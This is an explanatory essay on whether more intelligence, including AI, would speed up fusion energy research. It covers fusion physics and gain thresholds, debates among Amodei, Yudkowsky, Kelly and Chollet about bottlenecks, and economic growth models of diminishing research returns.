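# Would more intelligence solve hard scientific problems faster? Nuclear fusion and diminishing returns to research

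## The question and the physics of controlled fusion

Controlled nuclear fusion means joining light atomic nuclei in a machine, as the sun does in its core, and using the energy released to make electricity. Research on it goes back to the 1950s, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Because the effort has been long and the potential benefit is large, fusion has become a stock example in arguments about what limits science. Some people think hard problems stay unsolved mainly because humans are not clever enough, while others think experiments, machines and materials limit how fast they can be solved.

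The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) summarized the first view in *Superintelligence*, writing that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops and that machines could remove that limit. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, framed the question in more measurable terms in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He applied the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from a little more of one input, to intelligence, and asked how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period.

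If the thinking applied to a hard problem became much better, faster or more plentiful while everything else stayed the same, how much sooner would someone solve it?

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* named three types of machine mind, one faster, one more plentiful and one better. Reference entries on the Effective Altruism Forum define all three. *Speed superintelligence*, by Pablo, describes a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, describes a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or system across many general fields. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

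More intelligence could mean faster thinking, more minds or abler minds, and each would help fusion research differently. If an experiment fell short of its expected temperature, a much faster physicist could finish the analysis in an hour but would still have to wait for the machine's next run. A thousand extra physicists could check many explanations at once, though some would check the same ones. An abler physicist might notice that the whole design is a dead end and save ten years of construction. Evidence about one of these gains doesn't necessarily apply to the others. For example, the growth of the scientific workforce is evidence about the effect of adding minds, but much weaker evidence about the effect of minds abler than any human's. Forecasts about AI usually combine all three gains. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times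 human speed and runs as millions of copies.

### Fixed targets and endless growth

The answer also depends on what counts as success. A working fusion plant is a fixed target that someone has to reach once, whereas engineers who double the number of transistors on a chip then want to double it again.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used an economically efficient fusion reactor as his opening example of a problem whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. His model gives such a problem a threshold, D. Spend less than D on it and you have nothing; spend D and you have the solution. If all anyone can say beforehand is that D lies somewhere between x and y, with every doubling in that range equally likely to contain it, then

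chance of success by the time effort reaches z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If the plausible range runs from 1 to 1,000 units of effort, each doubling of total effort adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If a field has already spent 100 units and failed, the remaining range is 100 to 1,000, and continuing to 200 units gives a 30 percent chance of success. In this model, faster or more numerous minds get through the effort sooner. Abler minds might lower D itself, but the model treats all resources as alike, a simplification that Cotton-Barratt acknowledges.

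Fusion fits the model imperfectly. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems combine a part of unknown difficulty with a long, predictable part, which sets a minimum for the total difficulty. Building a power station looks like this predictable kind of work. Fusion researchers can also see partial progress, so they know more than just that the problem is still unsolved.

Cotton-Barratt argued in a companion essay that returns should be roughly logarithmic for whole fields containing many separate problems. If the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are not systematically more valuable, each doubling of the total work yields roughly the same benefit. Going from 100 to 200 units of work would then benefit a field about as much as going from 50 to 100 did. This slowdown is central when the goal is endless growth, but it may hardly matter for a fixed target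 within reach, which is one reason to be careful about applying lessons from computer chips to fusion.

Economists who measure such slowdowns define research effort as the amount of research done in a period. They usually calculate it by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers. Research productivity is the growth rate of the thing being improved, such as chip density or crop yield, divided by research effort. No fusion power plant exists, so measuring research productivity in fusion requires a proxy whose growth can be measured.

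### Why fusion is the usual example

The basic physics of controlled fusion is old. In 1955 John Lawson, working in Britain, set out the conditions a useful fusion system would have to meet, and the broad targets have changed little since. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, called the physics "very straightforward" and said the hard part is creating the conditions in a laboratory.

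Fusion also has an unusually clear goal. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, looks for problems with a huge space of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator, and an objective that a computer can maximize or minimize. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes fusion as having these features and as a "root node" problem, one whose solution would open up whole branches of research. Hassabis has forecast a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with AI leading to new materials that could solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar power (Fortune, 2026).

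According to Budil, the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls used a pencil and one-dimensional simulations in the 1960s to predict that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would create fusion conditions. When the laboratory finally got more fusion energy out of a target than the laser had put in, it needed two million joules. Perhaps a much abler theorist, or Nuckolls with a modern computer, would have caught much of that error without experiments. But in Budil's account, Livermore learned how hard the problem was by building ever more energetic lasers. The account doesn't show how much of this could have been learned without building them.

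### The reaction and the conditions it needs

The easiest fusion reaction to achieve joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The reaction produces a helium nucleus and a free neutron, which together have slightly less mass than the original nuclei. The missing mass appears as energy, 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) per reaction. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV and the helium nucleus 3.5 MeV.

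The neutron has no electric charge, so magnetic fields can't hold it. It leaves the fuel and deposits its energy in the surrounding structure, where a plant would collect the heat. Engineers must also make new tritium there and deal with damaged materials. The helium nucleus is charged, so it can stay in the fuel and heat it. Fusion fuel that keeps itself hot therefore does so with about a fifth of the energy it releases.

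The fuel has to be very hot because atomic nuclei all carry positive charge and repel one another. Only fast-moving ones get close enough to fuse. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei, and a plasma constantly loses energy as X-rays when its electrons swerve past nuclei. Samuel Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, a review of Lawson's analysis and of the experiments since, work out where the two effects balance. Below 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 50 million degrees Celsius, a deuterium–tritium plasma radiates more than its helium nuclei can replace. Packing in more fuel doesn't help, because heating and radiation both rise with the square of the density. (A laser target escapes part of this limit, since its dense outer shell traps much of the radiation.)

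Heat also leaks out by conduction. Physicists describe the leak by the energy confinement time, τ, the time it takes for as much energy to escape as the plasma contains. For a plasma of density n, temperature T and volume V at a steady temperature, the power going in must equal the power going out:

outside heating + helium heating = radiation + 3nTV/τ

With no outside heating, the equation describes ignition, the state in which the plasma keeps itself hot. The usual measure of how close a device has come to ignition is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu find that ignition requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, with the minimum at a temperature of 14 keV, or roughly 160 million degrees. A plasma needs only about a sixth of that for its fusion power to equal the heating power it absorbs.

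At 14 keV, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds to ignite. At ten times that density, it would need only a fifth of a second. These figures assume a uniform and perfectly pure plasma, and real devices generally have to exceed them. Density and time can be traded against each other, but increasing them can't make up for a temperature that is too low. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that compresses magnetized fuel. MagLIF exceeded a triple product of 10²¹, which looks like breakeven on a chart, but its fuel was at only 2.6 keV, too cold for that triple product to indicate breakeven.

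The triple product can serve as the growing quantity needed to measure research productivity, but only up to a point. In laser fusion, it stops being useful after ignition because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner, so the triple product falls while the energy output rises.

### Holding or compressing the fuel

Magnetic devices hold thin fuel for a long time. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so engineers bend the field into a ring, which has no ends where the plasma could escape. In a plain ring, the field is stronger on the inside than on the outside, which makes the particles drift out, so the field lines also have to twist as they go round. A tokamak produces much of the twist by driving a large electric current through the plasma, while a stellarator produces it mainly with external coils that have complicated shapes. The stellarator is harder to design and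 build, but it doesn't have to sustain a large current, which can make the plasma unstable.

Laser devices compress the fuel so that it fuses in the brief time before it flies apart, while only its own inertia holds it together. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, the laser heats the inside of a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a fuel capsule in the can, and the recoil drives the rest inward. A hot spot at the centre ignites first, and the burn spreads into the colder, denser fuel around it. In other designs, the beams strike the capsule directly.

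Little of the energy in a fusion laser reaches the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that about 0.9 percent of it ends up in the imploding fuel when the light is first converted to X-rays, and 6 percent when the beams strike the target directly. A magnetic device gets about 90 percent of its heating power into the plasma. This is why a laser device effectively has to ignite its fuel to break even, while a magnetic plant could run with some outside heating.

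### Scientific gain, engineering gain and affordable electricity

Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in, so its value depends on where one measures the input. Scientific gain counts as input only the heating energy that reaches the plasma vessel or the laser target. A value of 1 is scientific breakeven, which the National Ignition Facility first passed in December 2022. Scientific gain leaves out the electricity that the lasers or heaters consumed and the losses in turning heat back into electricity.

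Engineering gain includes both. It is the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it feeds back into its own fusion system, and Wurzel and Hsu relate it to scientific gain as follows:

engineering gain = (efficiency of making electricity) × (efficiency of heating) × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

An ordinary steam cycle turns about 40 percent of the heat into electricity. Magnetic devices might turn 70 percent of the electricity they use into heating, and lasers in a future plant perhaps 10 percent. At those efficiencies, a magnetic plant would generate as much electricity as it uses at a scientific gain of about 2.6, and a laser plant at 24. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a magnetic plant needs a scientific gain of roughly 20, and a laser plant roughly 100, to have a worthwhile amount of electricity left to sell. When they updated their review in August 2025, the highest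 laser gain Livermore had announced was 4.13, and the highest it had published in a peer-reviewed journal was 1.5.

A fusion plant could in principle produce net electricity without reaching scientific breakeven. A design that recovered 95 percent of all its output energy as electricity and reinjected part of it at 90 percent efficiency could supply a grid at a scientific gain of only 0.5. No plant with an ordinary steam cycle comes near that recovery rate.

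A plant with excellent engineering gain could still produce electricity that is too expensive to sell. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026) adapts Lawson's reasoning to this problem. Lawson balanced energy gains against losses per unit of plasma volume, while the paper balances economic gains against losses per unit of surface area. It uses the plant's power density, the cost of financing the plant and its components, and the total fusion energy that passes through each square metre. A wall that wears out after absorbing little energy adds to the plant's costs even if the plasma performs well.

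People who say that greater intelligence would "solve fusion" presumably mean that it would lead to affordable electricity, and plasma performance is a poor guide to that. Wurzel and Hsu consider economics and public acceptance as important as energy gain. They also observe that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with weaker demonstrated plasma performance than tokamaks or lasers, because the companies expect those designs to be easier to make cheap and publicly acceptable.

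## Arguments for and against intelligence as the limiting input

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks intelligence matters to scientific progress but is not the only thing that does. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior minds would solve every scientific problem within days and the idea that they would add very little. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, criticizes the first idea but still expects AI to speed up discovery. They disagree about what much better thinking would do to the time researchers spend building, testing and waiting.

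The case for intelligence as the main limit on fusion goes roughly like this:

1. A fusion power plant is physically possible, so some series of designs and experiments leads to one.
2. Researchers are slow to find that series partly because they think slowly, miss connections and run experiments that teach them little.
3. Better thinking also shortens the work that isn't thinking, because it finds ways to need fewer tests or to run them faster.
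4. Therefore, much greater intelligence would produce a plant much sooner.

Premise 3 matters most. Without it, even instant thinking saves only the time that researchers now spend thinking. If thinking takes up a share p of their total time, the work can go at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), the engineer Karthik Duraisamy puts the share for pure mathematics at perhaps 90 percent, which allows at most a tenfold speed-up. In a field where researchers spend half their time thinking, the work could go at most twice as fast.

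### How better thinking could save experiments

Amodei lists five things that hold research back however clever the researchers are: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. All five apply to fusion. Machines take years to build, nobody has data from a working power plant, plasma is turbulent, new plants need licences, and physics sets a minimum temperature for ignition.

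Most of these limits can loosen over time. Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, for example, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent ones would do much better, except that they might build a bigger accelerator sooner. In this picture, intelligence gradually works around the other limits, and the main uncertainty is how fast. (The economist Benjamin Jones opens a paper on AI and research with Amodei's passage about marginal returns to intelligence.)

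For biology, Amodei guesses at a tenfold speed-up, or 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, mostly new tools and techniques, drive most of the field's progress, and he sees three signs that these discoveries depend on skill. The same people often make several of them. Many could also have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And successful projects often began small and unpromising, so money wasn't decisive. Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up because experiments and hardware need a minimum number of rounds.

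These signs are weaker in fusion. Many of its best-known results came from huge, expensive machines such as Livermore's lasers. Amodei also thinks most big biological discoveries are independent of one another, so researchers can pursue many at once. If advances in fusion depend more on earlier advances, the tenfold figure is probably too high for fusion.

Some readers find Amodei too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided with far more intellectual labour than civilization has ever spent on a topic. Another suggests that humanlike robots could make physical experiments at least ten times faster. Both challenges are reasonable, but neither commenter describes a shortcut for any particular experiment.

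Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, compare research to a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, two-fifths of the original time. Similarly, faster thinking speeds up only part of research if the experiments stay the same.

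Yudkowsky and Soares argue that greater intelligence would change which experiments are run. A better thinker may realize that old data already contain the answer, or may find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could build faster apparatus, run many rough tests in parallel, or measure many things at once, even if the results take enormous effort to untangle. Sometimes it could skip the test and build something that works whichever of its leading theories is right. In fusion, this might mean giving a machine adjustable coils so that it can produce several magnetic fields.

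Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of a 15-year plan and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is weaker support than it looks, since the whole project still took 13 years, presumably in part because people had to develop those methods first.

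Space probes are a closer match to fusion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers test constantly and fix what breaks, while probe builders plan carefully and pack in as many experiments as they can because launches are expensive. Large fusion experiments are expensive too, and their designers probably do much of this already, so a more intelligent designer would have less room to improve on them.

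Simulation may have more room for improvement. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the simulations that help scientists design and interpret fusion experiments can take weeks on huge supercomputers and many months elsewhere, so scientists often accept less accuracy to save time. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?* suggests replacing experiments with simulations where the outcome doesn't depend on fine-grained physics that is unknown or takes too much computing power to simulate. Fusion often doesn't meet that condition today. Better theory or much more computing power could change this, but it is hard to say by how much.

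Yudkowsky and Soares also cite general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and astronomers first tested on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse results. Theory has a worse record in laser fusion, where Nuckolls's early estimate of the laser energy needed was far too low.

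### The comparison with chimpanzees

Another argument on this side is that machine minds could be abler than human ones, not just faster. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky notes that humans share 95 percent of their genetic material with chimpanzees, yet only humans have built rockets and walked on the Moon. A modest biological difference went with an enormous difference in ability. If machine minds could exceed human ones by a similar margin, they might find solutions that people wouldn't recognize. Someone in 1517 couldn't have told from the design of an air conditioner that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure and temperature are related. There may be a way to fusion that would look equally strange to a physicist today.

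This comparison is weak evidence about speed. People with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without writing or metal tools, so better brains made advanced technology possible but didn't produce it quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, not because of their biology. If they are right, a more intelligent mind would still have to develop the next set of tools, which takes work in the physical world.

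Yudkowsky answers that knowledge built up slowly because of human weaknesses. Every child has to learn from scratch, and people exchange ideas through speech, which conveys little at a time, whereas a machine can copy its knowledge. The argument therefore depends on whether human brains or the world caused the slow pace, and the chimpanzee comparison can't show which.

Yudkowsky's best evidence that intelligence is the limiting input is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed human players within three days. But a computer can simulate a game of Go exactly and almost instantly, which nobody can do for a fusion machine.

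### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, an essay on the blog *The Technium*, Kelly uses the title word for the belief that thinking hard enough about a problem will solve it. Kelly argues that intelligence alone can't solve hard problems because they require data that nobody has yet, and the experiments that produce those data take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. No AI, Kelly writes, could come up with working fusion in a day by thinking over past nuclear experiments, and physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly (2017) later listed the idea that superintelligence could solve most problems among five assumptions that lack evidence.

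The premises are plausible for fusion, but the conclusion doesn't rule out much, since a problem that takes more than a day could take one year or a hundred. Yudkowsky objects to a similar step in Chollet's reasoning, arguing that proving a task needs some experience doesn't prove that it needs a lot. How long fusion would take depends mainly on how much of the necessary data already exists, and Kelly gives no estimate of that.

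Other writers on fusion disagree about what is missing. A participant in another LessWrong discussion, *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, says people already understand in detail what a reactor requires but are still at least 15 years from having one. That suggests knowledge isn't the bottleneck, though knowing the requirements is different from knowing a cheap design that meets them. Carnegie Mellon University's *How AI can unlock fusion energy* says progress is held back by the traditional way of doing research, in which one scientist tests one hypothesis with one experiment. It proposes AI that reasons about all the data and hypotheses together, and calls sustaining the plasma's temperature and pressure the biggest hurdle. *AI ignites innovation in fusion*, from ITER, the international project to build a giant tokamak in France, also lists materials that can resist intense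 neutron bombardment among the common challenges. Better plasma control would reveal little about how such materials age.

### Chollet on growing effort and steady progress

In the 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argues that scientific progress stayed roughly linear while the number of scientists and their computing power grew exponentially. In Chollet's view, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. If discoveries get harder as fast as research effort grows, a sudden increase in machine intelligence would soon face the same difficulty.

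Chollet supports this with a toy model. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each requiring a random amount of effort and having a random impact, both between 0 and 100. Each researcher in turn has 100 points of effort and chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially, so exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress.

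The model doesn't imply this. If researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort, the total impact of the first k researchers is about 816 × √k. This gives 816, 338 and 259 points for the first three researchers, close to the simulated values, and the formula works for roughly the first 17. Four times the effort then produces twice the progress, and exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the growth rate. Progress falls off more steeply only when the field starts to run out of discoveries. Chollet acknowledges that the result requires a finite supply of discoveries and that new paradigms open up new fields, but assumes that paradigms run out in the same way.

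Whether progress looks "linear" also depends on the scale. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows computer chess ratings rising in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. But on the rating scale, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64 percent, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A straight line in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Economists have since measured falling research productivity with firmer measures than Chollet's impressions of physics.

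Most of the historical evidence is about adding researchers rather than making them more intelligent. Chollet considered greater intelligence in a 2017 essay quoted in Mind Matters (2018). He noted that Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and James Watson one of 124, about the same as many mediocre scientists, and that few of the roughly 50,000 people with IQs of 170 or more will ever solve a problem nearly as important as Watson's. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so differences between them are weak evidence about a mind with a hundred times the capacity. He agrees that recent scientific progress looks roughly linear but blames bureaucracy. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, he would expect progress in AI to speed up perhaps fiftyfold.

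In AI Podcast Clips' interview clip *François Chollet*, Chollet says people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His laboratory, Ndea, aims to build AI that accelerates scientific progress, according to The Decoder.

### Real-world testing and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through society. They argue that safety, organizations and laws limit the speed of the later stages, so better AI methods don't automatically bring faster results. Factory owners got little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their factories around it.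 Self-driving cars improved through a learning loop much like the one that taught the program AlphaZero to play chess, but they took more than two decades instead of hours because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of real-world driving.

A fusion plant would face some of these delays, since it needs licences, suppliers and investors. Others seem less relevant, because its customers could use the electricity without reorganizing anything and a failed plasma experiment mostly endangers equipment. Amodei adds that institutions can move quickly when a product works very well, as when regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Whether fusion would get similar treatment probably depends on how cheap and safe the first plants are.

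In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the number of published papers has grown exponentially without matching progress. They fear that AI could widen this gap by making papers easier to produce.

### What each side predicts for fusion

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says people debate how good AI will become but rarely work out how hard a particular technology is to build. The research group proposes choosing one technology, stating what AI will be available, and estimating how long that AI would need. Most writers in this debate haven't done this for fusion, but their arguments have different implications for it.

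Both sides should expect simulation, data analysis, plasma control and design to speed up first, because that work happens on computers. Even a tenfold gain there would fit either view. They differ more about the rest:

| Part of the work | If intelligence is the main limit | If building and testing are the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma experiments | Each advance takes far fewer runs | Runs become somewhat more useful, but the wait for machine time remains |
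| New machines | Most perform as predicted, so developers can skip intermediate ones | Surprises stay common, and each machine still has to teach the designers of the next |
| Wall materials | Researchers find much faster tests or designs that put less strain on the wall | Long exposure tests still set the pace |
| Construction and licensing | Simpler designs cut the time several-fold | Times stay close to those of other large energy projects |

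Suppose the remaining work would take 30 years at today's pace, with thinking accounting for a third of that time. Instant thinking would cut the total to 20 years. To match Amodei's tenfold figure for biology and finish in three years, better thinking would also have to make building and testing almost seven times faster. Fusion researchers could check this by recording how long each stage takes and how many experimental runs each advance requires.

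Materials research is the part of fusion development most likely to stay slow. *A conversation with Claude*, by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, predicts that AI science will face only constraints that human science also faces, including sparse data. Simulations can't yet reliably make up for the missing data. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* gives the example of germanium, a semiconductor that a widely used simulation method wrongly shows as a conductor. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI should find a way round the slow materials tests, perhaps by designing a stronger neutron source or a reactor with walls that are cheap to replace.

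## Growth models: what it means for ideas to get harder to find

Economists describe research with the idea production function, a short equation that relates the rate of progress to research effort and the level already reached. When they say that ideas are getting harder to find, they mean that one number in this equation is greater than zero. The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much sooner results would come if research effort suddenly grew tenfold, and this estimate is very different for a fixed target than for endless growth.

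### From Romer's equation to Jones's

Let A stand for the level reached so far. It could be the number of transistors on a chip or, for a whole economy, total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Let S stand for research effort. The simplest possibility is that A's growth rate is proportional to effort:

growth rate of A = α × S

Here α is a constant. The economist Paul Romer used an equation like this in a 1990 paper that later earned him a Nobel Prize. In this model, if 100 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, 200 produce 4 percent. If the number stays at 100, growth continues at 2 percent forever.

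This is a strong assumption, because the same 100 people have to make ever larger absolute gains. Romer justified it by arguing that today's engineers can draw on everything earlier engineers worked out. History also seemed to rule out any long decline in growth. *Draft for comment*, an essay for The Roots of Progress, quotes the calculation that convinced Romer. If incomes had always grown by 2 percent a year, a person in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year in today's money, so growth must have sped up since then. But Romer also wrote that this kind of theory couldn't settle whether research opportunities were petering out.

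The economist Charles Jones pointed out the problem in 1995. (Benjamin Jones, mentioned earlier, is a different economist.) The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. According to Romer's equation, this fivefold rise should have turned growth of 2 percent into growth of about 10 percent, and nothing like that had happened. Jones proposed a more general equation. In slightly different notation, it is the one that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses to interpret the past and future of the American economy:

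growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Romer's equation is the special case in which λ = 1 and β = 0.

The parameter λ accounts for researchers doing work that others are already doing. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

The symbol β combines two effects that pull in opposite directions. Past ideas help researchers by giving them better tools and theories. But researchers also tend to find the easy ideas early, which leaves the hard ones for their successors. Romer's β of zero means that the help from past ideas is just strong enough for the same team to keep making the same percentage gains. The table shows what happens to a team's yearly gains once A has doubled, for several values of β:

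| β | Absolute gain per year | Percentage gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doubles | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41 percent | Falls by 29 percent |
| 1 | Stays the same | Halves |
| 3.1 | Falls by 77 percent | Falls by 88 percent |

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) count ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title. By this measure, ideas can get "harder to find" while each researcher achieves more in absolute terms. The value of 3.1 is the published version's estimate for the whole US economy (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

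For their main results, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. Their measure of effort already gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn lower wages. They also expect more duplication when research expands within a single year than when it expands gradually. If they are right, a sudden tenfold increase in research effort, as might happen with AI, would have a lower λ than the same increase spread over 50 years.

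### Why steady growth needs growing effort

Suppose A grows at a constant rate. Then S^λ × A^(−β) must also stay constant, so S^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. This gives the condition for steady growth:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, growth of 1 percent a year requires research effort to grow by 3.1 percent a year, doubling about every 22 years. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in place.

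Such growth in effort is hard to sustain with people alone. Jones reports that research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. Jones calculates that if the population grows by 1 percent a year, and each 1 percent increase in research effort raises living standards by a third of a percent, growth in living standards would eventually fall from 2 percent a year to about 0.3 percent.

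Progress would slow if research effort stayed constant, but it wouldn't stop. If growth started at 1 percent a year and β were 3.1, growth would take 32 years to fall to half a percent. After a century, A would be 58 percent higher than at the start, compared with about 170 percent higher if growth had stayed at 1 percent. *Draft for comment* similarly says that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation.

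There are other possible explanations for what Jones noticed in 1995. Phil Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, describes a rival school of economists who think that a larger population mainly develops more products, so the effort spent on each product stays the same, and so does the rate at which it improves. Bloom and colleagues tried to test this by looking at single products and found that the effort spent on improving each one had also grown. Trammell doesn't think this settles the matter, because companies may give up on a product that has become hard to improve and replace it with a new one. Others blame red tape, or research that companies do mainly to protect their market position.

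Trammell's best guess is that most of the slowdown, but not all of it, comes from ideas getting harder to find. The rest could be due to how people organize research, and better organization might reverse that part.

### Ten times the effort when the goal is growth

Take an economy in which A grows by 1 percent a year because research effort grows by 3.1 percent, again with λ = 1 and β = 3.1. One day research effort jumps to ten times what it would otherwise have been, and from then on it keeps growing by 3.1 percent a year. The growth rate of A also jumps tenfold, to 10 percent. But A now rises faster, so the remaining ideas get harder sooner, and the extra growth fades:

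| Years after the jump | Growth rate of A | Level of A compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | The same |
| 3 | 5.6 percent | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 2.9 percent | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 1.2 percent | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 1.0 percent | 2.1 times |

In the long run, growth returns to 1 percent, but A stays 10^(λ/β), or about 2.1, times as high as it would otherwise have been.

Ten times the research effort yields about twice the technology. At 1 percent a year, A would have taken about 74 years to rise that much, so the economy ends up permanently 74 years ahead of its old schedule. Research effort would also have taken about 74 years to grow tenfold at its normal rate.

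How quickly the extra growth fades depends heavily on β. Jones considers an economy growing at 2 percent whose long-run rate is 1 percent. With a β of 3, half of the extra growth disappears in 14 years. With a β of 0.2, roughly the value for computer chips, that takes about 200 years. So a burst of effort could speed up chip development for generations, but most of its effect on growth in the whole economy would be over within a few decades.

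### Ten times the effort when the goal is a fixed target

For a fixed target such as a fusion power plant, it helps to add up progress over time. Jones solves the equation for the level reached at any date:

A^β = (starting level of A)^β + β × (total of α × S^λ over the years since)

The total on the right is cumulative effective research, meaning research after allowing for duplication. The level reached depends only on the starting level and this total, so reaching any target takes a fixed amount of effective research. Cotton-Barratt's threshold D is much the same, except that nobody knows it in advance.

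Suppose a target is 30 years away at constant effort. Ten times the effort pays its price 10^λ times as fast:

time to reach the target = 30 years / 10^λ

With ten times the research effort, a target that was 30 years away is 3 years away if λ is 1, and about 9.5 years away if λ is 0.5. The formula doesn't contain β because the original 30 years already include the extra research that a high β requires. For example, an economy that starts with 1 percent growth and keeps its research effort constant needs 69 years to double A if β is 0, and 244 years if β is 3.1. If λ is 1, ten times the effort reduces these to about 7 and 24 years, a tenth of the original in each case.

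Multiplying effort saves less time if effort was going to grow anyway. Suppose the 30-year estimate assumed that effort would rise by 4 percent a year. With λ = 1, reaching the target would then take 58 years at today's level of effort, because the estimate relied on larger efforts in later years. Multiplying effort by ten in every year would bring the target forward to about 5.2 years from now. With λ = 0.5, the same increase would bring it to about 11.6 years from now.

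Jones shows that if the number of researchers falls at a steady rate, knowledge approaches a ceiling, and targets above it will never be reached. At a decline of 4 percent a year with λ = 1, all future research adds up to only 25 years of today's effort, so a target that requires 30 years of it would never be reached. Ten times the effort, even if it shrank at the same rate, would reach that target in a little over three years.

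Falling research productivity therefore doesn't, on its own, rule out reaching a fixed goal sooner with more effort. Chollet's argument that discoveries get harder as fast as effort grows is about the pace of open-ended progress. Concluding from it that AI would hardly speed up fusion requires a further reason, such as a very low λ or delays in fusion that the equation leaves out. The equation doesn't show that fusion can be sped up tenfold either, since nobody knows its λ.

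These examples treat extra intelligence as extra researchers working side by side. If instead the same team and all its equipment ran ten times faster, 30 years would become 3 whatever λ was, because there would be no new colleagues to duplicate anyone's work. Speeding up only the thinking would save less time.

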